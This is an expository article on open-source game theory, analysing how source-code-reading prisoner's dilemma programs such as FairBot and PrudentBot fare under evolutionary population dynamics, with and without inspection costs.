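# How Source-Code-Reading Strategies Fare in Evolving Populations

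## The game, the programs and the population models

Open-source game theory is the study of games between computer programs that can read one another's source code before they act. Its best-known result is that such programs can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each has a reason to defect. They can do this even when reputation doesn't matter and there is no later round in which to retaliate. Most of the theory deals with two programs at a time, and with whether either author could gain by submitting a different program. Evolutionary game theory, which began in biology, deals with large populations in which strategies that earn more become more common. Combining the two raises the harder question of which code-reading programs do well when the mix of opponents keeps changing and some of the newcomers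 defect.

### The game

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets 3 points (the reward, R). If both defect, each gets 1 (the punishment, P). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 (the temptation, T) and the cooperator gets 0 (the sucker's payoff, S). A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way therefore get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. The worked examples use these payoffs unless a study has its own.

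In a program game, each player chooses a program instead of a move. The program takes the opponent's source code as input and outputs C or D, and the two outputs determine the payoffs as usual. Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium in 2004 as a pair of programs where neither player can get a higher payoff by replacing only their own program. Andrew Critch, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), describes this as an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the "meta-game" of choosing which program to play.

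In the ordinary game, a player who switches from C to D gains because the other player's move stays the same. In a program game, the other program can read the switch in the code and change its own move, which removes the gain. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent observes, the pure equilibria of the program game (those in which nobody randomizes over programs) have exactly the outcomes of the ordinary game. For the prisoner's dilemma that means mutual defection, so cooperation depends on deviations being visible.

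Letting programs read each other's source code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against an opponent that defects regardless of the code it reads.

### The standard programs

Five programs come up again and again. In pseudocode, where `opponent(X)` means the move the opponent makes when it reads the code of X:

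```
CooperateBot(opponent):
    return C

DefectBot(opponent):
    return D

CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code = CliqueBot's code:  return C
    else:                                   return D

FairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(FairBot) = C:  return C
    else:                                            return D

PrudentBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(PrudentBot) = C
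       and a proof that opponent(DefectBot) = D:     return C
    else:                                            return D
```

CooperateBot and DefectBot ignore their input. The other three are conditional cooperators, meaning that they cooperate only with opponents that pass some test.

CliqueBot is the oldest of the three. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), R. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, well before Tennenholtz. The comparison is easy to carry out because a program can hold a copy of its own text through a standard trick called quining. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 3 each. Against CliqueBot, an author who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1, so a pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium. The equilibrium is fragile because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem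 and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* points out, adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) introduces FairBot, a program designed to cooperate with a wider range of opponents. FairBot considers what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It searches for this proof in Peano arithmetic, the usual axiom system for the whole numbers, which can also encode statements about programs. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot cooperates only when its opponent does too, so it never receives the sucker's payoff. Researchers call such a program unexploitable.

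FairBot cannot be run as literally defined, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a proof exists. The runnable version looks only at proofs up to some length k. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call it DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation"; Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. The limit matters when it is small, which Critch and his coauthors illustrate with a mirror-image program that cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent defects. With a limit of ten characters, this program cannot prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets a payoff of 0. With a limit of a billion characters, which they put at around 200 thousand pages, it finds the proof and defects.

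Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect. The FairBots cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if a formal system can prove, for some statement P, the conditional "if P has a proof, then P is true", then the system can prove P itself. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. If A has a proof, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if B has a proof, then A is true. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half, so if "A and B" has a proof,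 "A and B" is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B", so both searches succeed and the two FairBots cooperate.

Critch's bounded version of the theorem gives the same result for two DupocBots once k is large enough. The two programs need not share any text, so FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. The mirror-image program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though it looks friendlier than DupocBot. The same Löbian argument shows that each will find a proof that the other defects.

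A more direct way to predict an opponent is to run it. The trouble comes when the opponent's first step is to run the program that is running it, and so on without end. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a fix in 2019, which he calls the ε-grounded FairBot:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:  return C
    otherwise:           return opponent(GroundedFairBot)
```

When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another inside it, but every level has a chance ε of returning C immediately. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that this must happen eventually, so the chain ends. At ε = 0.05, it takes 19 nested simulations on average. The innermost run returns C and every run above it copies that C, so the two programs always cooperate. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer also compare a more general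 version of this program to a player in a repeated game. The ε case corresponds to the first round, when there is no earlier move to react to, and each simulation supplies the "previous" move.

The grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable. With ε = 0.05, it cooperates with DefectBot one time in twenty, so it averages 0.95 where FairBot would get 1, and DefectBot averages 1.2. The equilibrium still holds if ε is not too large; in Oesterheld's version of the game, where the temptation payoff is 4, any positive ε up to two thirds works. He also proved that the simulating and proof-based FairBots cooperate with each other, and that PrudentBot cooperates with both after a small change that lets it tolerate opponents that occasionally cooperate with DefectBot. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Since the FairBots cooperate with each other, it is reasonable to treat "FairBot" as one kind of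 program in a population, with several possible mechanisms.

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to fix what they saw as a defect in FairBot, which cooperates with CooperateBot and scores 3 when it could safely defect and score 5. They anticipated the objection that this is simply decent behaviour, and answered that many things act like CooperateBot without being anyone to whom we owe a favour. For example, a cold virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something that would put its host in hospital, but people don't infect their friends in return.

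PrudentBot's second test catches such opponents, since CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot and therefore fails it. FairBot has to pass, so PrudentBot must be able to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. That requires proving that FairBot's own search finds no proof. Peano arithmetic cannot do this, because an inconsistent system proves everything and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues therefore have PrudentBot run its second search in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. They could then show that PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

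These results give the row player's payoff in every pairing of four of the programs:

| Row player | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

CliqueBot would have the same row as DefectBot here. It earns 3 only when it meets an exact copy of itself.

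The PrudentBot entries hold for the idealized program, which has no limit on proof length. A program with a limit can search for longer proofs but has no stronger proof system to use. Duclaux and colleagues found that the outcome then depends on how long a proof has to be to show that no shorter proof ends in a contradiction, which is an unsolved problem in logic. If the answer is favourable, the bounded PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with itself, as in the table. Otherwise it defects against both and would earn 5, 1, 1 and 1 across the table, the same as DefectBot.

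### From pairs to populations

Barasz and colleagues give a short argument that no program can be the best regardless of which other programs it plays. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everything else, and against that opponent X does worse than its rivals. In 2022, Critch and colleagues listed as an open problem when a population that contains DUPOCs will evolve into one in which every member rewards cooperation that others can verify. They suggested studying mixtures of CooperateBots, DefectBots, DUPOCs and PrudentBots, ideally with a penalty for proof search included in the payoffs.

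The most common tool for such questions is the replicator equation. Picture a very large population of programs that meet in random pairs. Let x_i be the share of program i, f_i its average payoff against a randomly drawn opponent, and f̄ the average payoff in the whole population. The share then changes at the rate

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄).

A program that earns more than the average gains ground, in proportion to its lead and to how common it already is.

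If each of the four programs in the table starts with a quarter of the population, a program's average payoff is the mean of its row, which is 1.5 for CooperateBot, 2 for DefectBot, 2.5 for FairBot and 3 for PrudentBot. The population average is 2.25. CooperateBot's share changes at the rate 0.25 × (1.5 − 2.25) = −0.1875, DefectBot's at −0.0625, FairBot's at +0.0625 and PrudentBot's at +0.1875. After a time step of 0.1, the shares are about 23.1%, 24.4%, 25.6% and 26.9%.

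The next step needs new payoffs because the mix of opponents has changed. PrudentBot's lead over FairBot, for example, comes entirely from exploiting CooperateBots. The lead always equals twice the CooperateBots' share of the population, so it shrinks as that share falls. In the long run, both CooperateBots and DefectBots disappear from this particular mixture, leaving some blend of FairBots and PrudentBots that all earn 3. From then on, f_i equals f̄ for both programs, and their shares stop changing.

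Biologists have a test for whether a population in which everyone runs the same program can keep out a newcomer. Write a(i, j) for what program i earns against program j. A resident program i is evolutionarily stable if, for every possible mutant j, one of two things holds:

- a(i, i) > a(j, i), so the mutant does worse against residents than they do against each other; or
- a(i, i) = a(j, i) and a(i, j) > a(j, j), so the two tie against residents, but residents do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself.

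The second condition matters because mutants also meet one another once there are a few of them. Replacing the final ">" with "≥" gives a weaker property called neutral stability. No mutant has an advantage over a neutrally stable resident, but some may do equally well. A type invades if it starts out rare and grows in number.

By this test CliqueBot is evolutionarily stable. Residents score 3 against each other, and any mutant scores at most 1 against them, even one that differs only by a comment. FairBot is only neutrally stable against the other three programs in the table, since CooperateBot and PrudentBot both score 3 in a population of FairBots, the same as the residents. PrudentBot resists invasion by CooperateBot and DefectBot but ties with FairBot. Although CliqueBot is the most brittle of the cooperative programs, it passes the strictest test because it cooperates only with exact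 copies of itself.

Programs can satisfy one definition of program equilibrium despite these ties. Duclaux and colleagues require only that no replacement program earn more than the original. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* is stricter and requires every replacement to earn less. Two CliqueBots satisfy both definitions, but two FairBots satisfy only the first, because replacing one with a CooperateBot would not lower its author's payoff.

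In an infinite population, two programs with equal payoffs keep their relative shares forever. Real populations are finite, so some programs leave more copies than others by luck and the shares change at random, which biologists call neutral drift. If a single mutant appears in a population of N programs and every member earns the same, each of the N is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole later population. The mutant therefore takes over with probability 1/N, or 1% in a population of 100. This probability is small, but a long enough run contains many mutants. Most drifting types also don't need to take over to matter, since becoming common for a while can be enough.

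The replicator equation on its own cannot introduce new programs, because a program whose share is zero stays at zero. Modellers therefore usually add mutation, a small chance that a copy turns into some other type. In the simplest models, the mutant comes from a short fixed list. When the programs are real code, a mutation may be an edit to the text, so the number of possible mutants is unlimited. The set of possible mutants has a large effect on the results, because a resident program that is stable against all four programs on a list can still be displaced by a fifth.

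Programs that earn the same against each other can also differ greatly in which other programs can invade them. In the set of programs that Duclaux and colleagues studied, CooperateBot and DupocBot earn the same when they meet only each other, but DefectBot does very well in a population of CooperateBots and badly in a population of DupocBots.

A program equilibrium can be far from a stable population. Two DefectBots are a program equilibrium, but FairBots can spread through a population of DefectBots. If FairBots make up a tenth of the population, every DefectBot still earns 1, whomever it meets. A FairBot earns 1 from DefectBots and 3 from other FairBots, an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so the FairBots' share grows. The same holds at any share above zero, because FairBot loses nothing against DefectBot and gains whenever it meets its own kind. DefectBot therefore ties on the first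 condition of the stability test and fails the second. In a finite population, a lone FairBot has no advantage because it has no other FairBot to meet, so it must survive by luck until a second one appears. The simulating version loses a little to DefectBots, so with ε = 0.05 it needs about 2.7% of the population before it earns more than they do.

A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 3 against a FairBot. But CooperateBots do equally well in a population of FairBots, so drift may bring them to a tenth of it. The FairBots still earn 3. A PrudentBot that arrives then earns 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2 and spreads, although it would have had no advantage in a population of FairBots alone. FairBot is still a best reply to FairBot, but FairBots are no longer the only opponents. If there are enough CooperateBots, DefectBots can invade too.

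## Naive cooperators that drift in and defectors that follow

A population of FairBots can hold quite a lot of CooperateBots before DefectBots are able to invade. Suppose that reading source code costs nothing, and that CooperateBots make up a share c of the population and FairBots the rest. A lone DefectBot earns T from each CooperateBot it meets and P from each FairBot, for an average of P + (T − P)c. Everyone else earns R. The DefectBot therefore earns more than the residents when

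c > (R − P)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is one half. If 40% of the population are CooperateBots, a DefectBot averages 2.6 against the residents' 3, and its line dies out. A larger temptation lowers the threshold, so at T = 9 a quarter would be enough. (The calculations here are original except where they carry an author's name. They apply the replicator equation and standard finite-population formulas to the payoff table for the four programs.)

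### How naive cooperators become common

Selection does not keep CooperateBots below the threshold. Without defectors, CooperateBots and FairBots both earn 3 from everyone they meet, so only chance changes their numbers.

Suppose one CooperateBot appears in a population of N. Because neither type has an advantage, the expected number of CooperateBots stays at 1. Eventually the line either dies out or reaches N/2. The average over those two outcomes must still be 1, so the chance of reaching N/2 is 2/N, or 2% in a population of 100. From there the line has an even chance of taking over, which makes its overall chance 1/N. *Replacers and their evolutionary stability in the Moran process on graphs* (2026) gives the same figure as the standard chance of a neutral invader taking over.

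A larger population produces more mutants, which offsets each mutant's smaller chance of success. If a fraction μ of all copies mutate into CooperateBots, a population of size N produces Nμ new CooperateBots per generation. Each has a 2/N chance of starting a successful line, so about 2μ such lines start per generation, whatever the population's size. At one mutation in 10,000 copies, that is one every 5,000 generations. Population size mainly affects how long the drift takes, because a neutral line needs on the order of N generations to become common.

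This bears on the open problem of when a population containing DUPOCs will come to reward verifiable cooperation. Critch and colleagues call a program that rewards it "G-fair" and point out that DUPOCs cooperate with every G-fair program. But CooperateBot is also G-fair, because it cooperates with everyone. DUPOCs treat CooperateBot as well as they treat a G-fair program that checks its opponents, so a population could become entirely G-fair and still have no defence against DefectBots.

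### What happens when the defectors arrive

Let f, c and d be the shares of FairBots, CooperateBots and DefectBots. Their average payoffs are:

- FairBot: 3 − 2d
- CooperateBot: 3 − 3d
- DefectBot: 1 + 4c

CooperateBots start losing ground to FairBots as soon as there are any defectors, because a FairBot gets 1 against a DefectBot and a CooperateBot gets 0. The DefectBots' invasion therefore reduces the share of CooperateBots, which made the invasion possible.

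To see how far it goes, it helps to count the other two types relative to FairBots. Let u = c/f and v = d/f. Under replicator dynamics, the ratio of two types grows at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. Substituting c = uf, d = vf and f = 1/(1 + u + v) gives

du/dt = −f u v

dv/dt = 2f v (u − 1).

The second equation shows that DefectBots gain on FairBots exactly as long as CooperateBots outnumber FairBots. Dividing it by the first removes time and leaves dv/du = −2 + 2/u. Integrating this shows that

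v + 2u − 2 ln u

stays constant, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a population starts with 75% CooperateBots, 25% FairBots, and a trace of DefectBots. Here u = 3 and v is almost 0, so the constant is 6 − 2 ln 3, or about 3.80. When CooperateBots have fallen to the same number as FairBots (u = 1), v has risen to 1.80 and DefectBots make up 47% of the population. Their share keeps rising slightly, because they are still growing relative to the CooperateBots, and peaks at almost exactly 50%, when the average payoff has fallen from 3 to 1.8. After the peak there are too few CooperateBots to exploit, and the DefectBots die out. v returns to zero when u is about 0.18, which leaves 15% CooperateBots and 85% FairBots.

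The same formula gives the outcome for other starting points:

| CooperateBots at the start | DefectBots at their peak | FairBots at their lowest | CooperateBots at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9% | 40% | 38% |
| 75% | 50% | 24% | 15% |
| 90% | 89% | 7% | 0.1% |

Even when DefectBots reach 89%, the FairBots fall from 10% to 7%. In this model, an invasion that starts from a tiny share of DefectBots can never cut the FairBots' share by more than half. The FairBots do badly while the DefectBots are exploiting CooperateBots, but the CooperateBots do worse.

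The population is more exposed to another invasion after a mild one than after a severe one. If 38% of the population are still CooperateBots at the end of an invasion, their chance of drifting back up to half before they die out is 0.38/0.5, or 76%. From 15% the chance is 30%, and from 0.1% it is negligible. Small outbreaks of defection should therefore come in clusters, with long quiet periods after large ones.

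### When the collapse lasts

Under the replicator equation, cooperation always recovers because the FairBots' share never reaches zero, but in a finite population it can. If 99 of 100 programs are CooperateBots, the FairBots fall to about half an individual at their lowest point by the formula, so the last one could easily disappear. The CooperateBots may also drift to 100% before any DefectBot appears. Either way, only naive programs are left to face the defectors. DefectBot always earns more than CooperateBot, so it takes over, and CooperateBots can't reinvade because one among DefectBots would earn 0.

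A few FairBots can get back in if the first one happens to survive until there are others. In the Moran process, a standard model of finite populations, one program at a time copies itself, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces a random member. In a population of 100 DefectBots, a single FairBot's descendants take over about 10% of the time, compared with 1% for a mutant with no advantage.

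We can calculate a long-run average from these chances if we assume that mutations are so rare that each mutant's line dies out or takes over before the next mutant appears, and that a mutant is equally likely to be either of the other two types. In a population of 100, a single CooperateBot mutant has a 1% chance of taking over from FairBots, a DefectBot mutant has a 41% chance of taking over from CooperateBots, and a FairBot mutant has a 10% chance of taking over from DefectBots. In the long run, the population consists of FairBots about 89% of the time, DefectBots 9% and CooperateBots 2%.

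The result depends heavily on how often each type of mutant is assumed to appear. A FairBot becomes a CooperateBot with one small edit, which removes the check and leaves "return C", while a DefectBot needs a proof search added to become a FairBot. If mutation produces FairBots a hundred times less often than the other types, the same calculation gives a population of DefectBots about 91% of the time. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012) reports a similar effect in standard models of reciprocity and altruistic punishment, which assume that every strategy can mutate into every other with equal probability. Replacing this with other reasonable assumptions shifted the results towards less cooperation.

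### PrudentBot as a guard

PrudentBot removes CooperateBots before they become common. Barasz and colleagues defended exploiting CooperateBot for a different reason, and only when the opponent's behaviour doesn't depend on predictions about anyone else. Their example was a cold virus, and they wrote that if it could predict what its host would do, one might well negotiate with it. If someone cared about the virus as much as about their friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

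The population argument comes from Critch and colleagues, who observed that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of existence and so make it harder for DefectBots to survive. They left this for later investigation, but it is easy to check for the idealized PrudentBot.

In a mixture of FairBots, CooperateBots and PrudentBots, let c be the CooperateBots' share and p the PrudentBots' share. A FairBot earns 3, a CooperateBot earns 3(1 − p) because it gets nothing from PrudentBots, and a PrudentBot earns 3 + 2c. If u is the ratio of CooperateBots to FairBots and w is the ratio of PrudentBots to FairBots, then 2u + 3w stays constant as the population evolves. Suppose CooperateBots have drifted up to half of the population, so that u = 1, and a trace of PrudentBots appears. The CooperateBots disappear, w rises to 2/3, and the population settles at 60% FairBots and 40% PrudentBots. A larger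 initial share of CooperateBots leads to a larger final share of PrudentBots.

PrudentBots also grow faster than DefectBots if both arrive at the same time. Both earn 5 from CooperateBots and 1 from DefectBots, but PrudentBots earn 3 from FairBots and from other PrudentBots, while DefectBots earn only 1 from each. In the population with 75% CooperateBots, rare PrudentBots initially grow at a rate of 1.5 and rare DefectBots at a rate of 1.

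PrudentBot needs its second test, which checks what the opponent would do to DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that a program in their class cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if it considers only how the opponent will treat it. Once such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates in return, so the program cannot distinguish it from CooperateBot. The two differ only in how they treat other programs. The second test therefore adds a proof search, which is a disadvantage if searching reduces fitness.

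The second test can also be too strict. Oesterheld gives PrudentBot a threshold θ, and an opponent passes if it provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The simulating FairBot with ε = 0.05 passes if θ is 0.9, but if θ is 0.99 it fails and PrudentBot treats it as a naive cooperator. A lower threshold is enough to keep defectors out. If everyone in a population cooperates with DefectBot with probability q, DefectBot earns 1 + 4q, which is less than 3 unless q is at least one half. Any θ above one half therefore excludes the programs that would make an invasion possible.

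PrudentBot still ties with FairBot, so FairBots can drift into a population of PrudentBots. If FairBots replace every PrudentBot, CooperateBots can drift in after them, and DefectBots can follow. In principle, then, PrudentBot only adds one more step to the process that lets defectors in.

The extra step makes a large difference in practice, because CooperateBots are at a disadvantage as long as any PrudentBots remain. With 5 PrudentBots in a population of 100, a CooperateBot earns about 5% less than a FairBot, and its chance of reaching half of the population falls from 2% to at most 0.4%. With 50 PrudentBots in a population of 1,000, the chance is less than one in a billion. If CooperateBots do reach 20%, each PrudentBot earns 3.4 while each FairBot earns 3, so PrudentBots multiply even if only a few remain. A single PrudentBot could still die out by chance before CooperateBots become that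 common.

With PrudentBot added to the rare-mutation calculation, and mutants again equally likely to be any other type, a population of 100 consists of PrudentBots about 63% of the time and FairBots 36%. It consists of DefectBots about 1% of the time, down from 9%.

### Punishing the exploiters

One objection is that other programs can read PrudentBot's code too, and might defect against it because of how it treats CooperateBots. Barasz and colleagues recognised that third parties could "punish" a program for doing well in a particular matchup. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with opponents that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot. They thought a TrollBot was unlikely to arise naturally, and wondered whether their reasoning could be formalised.

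TrollBot earns 3 from CooperateBots and 1 from FairBots, PrudentBots, DefectBots and its own copies, so its average payoff is 1 + 2c, where c is the share of CooperateBots in the population. DefectBot would earn 1 + 4c in the same population. TrollBot never does better than DefectBot and does worse whenever CooperateBots are present, so anything that lets TrollBots spread would let DefectBots spread faster.

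But TrollBot is a weak version of the objection, because it rewards programs for being nice to defectors. A more sensible punisher would protect naive cooperators and nobody else:

```
ProtectorBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(ProtectorBot) = C
       and a proof that opponent(CooperateBot) = C:   return C
    else:                                              return D
```

ProtectorBot cooperates with itself, FairBot and CooperateBot, and defects against DefectBot and PrudentBot. PrudentBot defects in return, so ProtectorBot and PrudentBot each earn 1 when they meet. PrudentBot scores 2 points more than FairBot against CooperateBot and 2 points less against ProtectorBot. Its lead over FairBot is therefore 2(c − g), where c is the share of CooperateBots and g is the share of ProtectorBots, so it outscores FairBot only if CooperateBots outnumber ProtectorBots. A PrudentBot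 that enters a population of ProtectorBots earns 1 per meeting, while the residents earn 3 from each other.

So the objection is right that PrudentBot can lose, but it is less clear whether ProtectorBots would be there to stop it. Punishing PrudentBots lowers the ProtectorBots' own payoff, leaving them with 2p less than FairBots in the same population. FairBots benefit from the punishment without sharing that loss, so selection favours them over ProtectorBots whenever PrudentBots are present. Without PrudentBots, the two earn the same, and FairBots can replace ProtectorBots by drift.

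If ProtectorBots took over, CooperateBots could again drift in, as they do among FairBots, because they would earn 3, the same as the residents. Once CooperateBots made up more than half the population, both DefectBots and PrudentBots could invade, since each earns 1 from a ProtectorBot and 5 from a CooperateBot. Punishing the exploitation of naive cooperators therefore leaves the population with the weakness that PrudentBot would have removed.

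### The same problem in repeated games

Evolutionary game theorists found this pattern decades ago in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players meet for an uncertain number of rounds and can react to earlier moves but cannot see each other's strategies. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, and he argued that such strategies were evolutionarily stable. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) replied in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no strategy without randomization can be stable in this sense.

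Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, explains Boyd and Lorberbaum's argument with two mutants. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. Among tit-for-tat players it always cooperates, so it earns exactly what they do. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and copies its opponent afterwards. Against tit-for-tat, this leads the two players to take turns defecting and average 2.5 per round. Against tit-for-two-tats, which doesn't retaliate after the first defection, both players cooperate from then on and average close to 3 per round in a long game. If mutation keeps a few suspicious players in the population, tit-for-two-tats spreads without drift. Boyd and Lorberbaum's general proof applies when the probability of another round is high enough, which means above one third with the usual payoffs.

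Matthijs van Veelen later called it "indirect invasion" when a neutral mutant allows a strategy to invade that could not have done so by itself. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) illustrates this with tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, which play the same roles as FairBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. The paper reports that no strategy in the repeated game is robust against indirect invasions if the set of possible strategies is rich enough, because for every equilibrium some sequence of mutants leads out of it.

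They also simulated this with finite automata, small machines whose current state determines the next move. Mutation could add, delete or rewire states, with no limit on size. Starting with everyone defecting, in populations of 512 and 1,024 and with a mutation probability of one in 10,000, they saw cooperation rise and collapse repeatedly. Cooperation can emerge there after suspicious tit-for-tat drifts in among the defectors, because a strategy that opens with two rounds of cooperation can then invade. FairBots can enter a population of DefectBots without such an intermediate strategy.

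The argument that no strategy is safe does not carry over to program games. In the repeated game, a player sees only the moves that are actually played. Two strategies that differ only in how they would respond to a defection look the same as long as nobody defects, so a cooperative strategy always has neutral mutants. A program can read its opponent's code, including the parts that have no effect on the present game. CliqueBot defects against any program whose code differs from its own, so it has no neutral mutants. *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (2012) notes that an evolutionarily stable strategy may fail when several mutants appear at once, but CliqueBots earn more than any of the mutants as long as all the mutants together make up less than a third of the population.

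PrudentBot falls in between. Its second test checks what its opponent would do against DefectBot, even if the two never meet. Tit-for-tat cannot get this kind of information, but PrudentBot checks only that one hypothetical meeting. Consider a program that defects if its opponent's text matches DefectBot's and cooperates otherwise. It passes both of PrudentBot's tests and earns 3, so it can drift into a population of PrudentBots. A copy of DefectBot with an added comment then earns 5 from it, and can invade once the text-matching programs exceed half of the population. So PrudentBot is also open to indirect invasion if any program can appear as a mutant.

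Barasz and colleagues worked mainly with programs that respond to what an opponent does and ignore how its code is written, which rules out this trick. A simulation with a fixed library of programs, like the one by Duclaux and colleagues, can only reveal stepping stones that are already in the library.

PrudentBot's counterpart in the repeated game is a strategy that Nowak and Sigmund (1993) called Pavlov in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*. Pavlov repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a 1 or a 0. If it defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 and keeps defecting. Brembs notes that this exploitation keeps strict cooperators out, and that a Pavlov-like strategy came to dominate in more than 80% of Nowak and Sigmund's 40 simulations. Brembs also describes a run in which more forgiving strategies drifted into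 a cooperative population and defectors then invaded, before a Pavlov-like strategy eventually took over. Pavlov needs a mistake to discover that an opponent is naive, whereas PrudentBot can learn this from the opponent's source code. Against an unconditional defector such as DefectBot, Pavlov alternates between cooperating and defecting and averages 0.5, while PrudentBot earns 1.

Mistakes can also restore stability in the repeated game by exposing differences between strategies that would otherwise stay hidden. According to *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, a deterministic strategy can be evolutionarily stable if there is always some chance of error and the strategy is the best response to itself after every possible history. Mutation can have a similar effect by regularly introducing unusual opponents. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity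 to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) finds that mutation makes cooperative equilibria more robust against neutral invasions.

The same should be true of FairBots. If mutation keeps 1% of the population as DefectBots, a FairBot earns 2.98 and a CooperateBot 2.97, so CooperateBots no longer drift neutrally. In a population of 10,000, that small difference reduces the chance that one CooperateBot's descendants grow to half the population from one in 5,000 to less than one in a billion. But maintaining that 1% takes a lot of mutation, with about one copy in 150 turning into a DefectBot. At a mutation rate of one in 10,000, DefectBots make up only about 0.015% of the population, and the effect is too weak to matter unless the population is in the tens of thousands.

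## What happens when reading the opponent costs something

So far, FairBots have read their opponents for free. In practice a proof search or a simulation takes computing time that a CooperateBot never spends, and Critch and colleagues suggested including a penalty for it in the payoffs. Suppose that a FairBot pays a fixed cost k in every encounter, and let f, c and d again be the shares of FairBots, CooperateBots and DefectBots. Their average payoffs are now:

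- FairBot: 3 − 2d − k
- CooperateBot: 3 − 3d
- DefectBot: 1 + 4c

(As before, the calculations are original unless they carry an author's name.)

A check saves a FairBot one point against a DefectBot, because the FairBot gets 1 instead of the 0 it would get by cooperating blindly. It saves nothing against the other two types. FairBots therefore do better than CooperateBots only if d is greater than k. With k = 0.2, this means DefectBots must make up more than a fifth of the population. If FairBots keep DefectBots below that share, selection favors CooperateBots over FairBots, whereas when k is zero CooperateBots can gain on FairBots only by drift.

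This makes CooperateBots take over much more often. In a population of 100 FairBots with k = 0.2, the descendants of a single CooperateBot take over about 6.7% of the time, compared with 1% when checking is free. The 6.7% hardly changes in larger populations, whereas a neutral mutant's chance of taking over is inversely proportional to population size. With 10,000 programs and one mutation per 10,000 copies, a line of CooperateBots that will outnumber the FairBots starts about every 15 generations, compared with every 5,000 when checking is free.

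Costs also cancel the protection that FairBots get from a small, steady supply of defectors. With 1% DefectBots, any cost above 0.01 gives CooperateBots the advantage.

### A balance that does not last

All three types can earn the same payoff. FairBots and CooperateBots tie when d = k, and CooperateBots and DefectBots tie when 1 + 4c = 3 − 3d. For k = 0.2, this gives 20% DefectBots, 35% CooperateBots and 45% FairBots, all earning 2.4. That is 0.6 less than the 3 they would earn under full cooperation. Inspection lowers each FairBot's payoff by 0.2, which accounts for only 0.09 of the loss when averaged over the whole population. The remaining 0.51 comes from defection.

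Replicator dynamics leave this mixture unchanged if the shares are exactly right, but any disturbance grows. If there are slightly too many DefectBots, CooperateBots lose ground to FairBots. The DefectBots then run short of programs to exploit and decline. With fewer DefectBots, checking is wasted again, so CooperateBots return and DefectBots follow them. Near the balance point, each cycle is about 2.7 times as wide as the one before, so a disturbance of one percentage point grows to about seven after two cycles.

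The ratios u = c/f and v = d/f show that the cycle never settles down. Without costs, a certain combination of the two stayed constant. With k = 0.2, the corresponding quantity is

W = 11(u − (7/9) ln u) + 4(v − (4/9) ln v).

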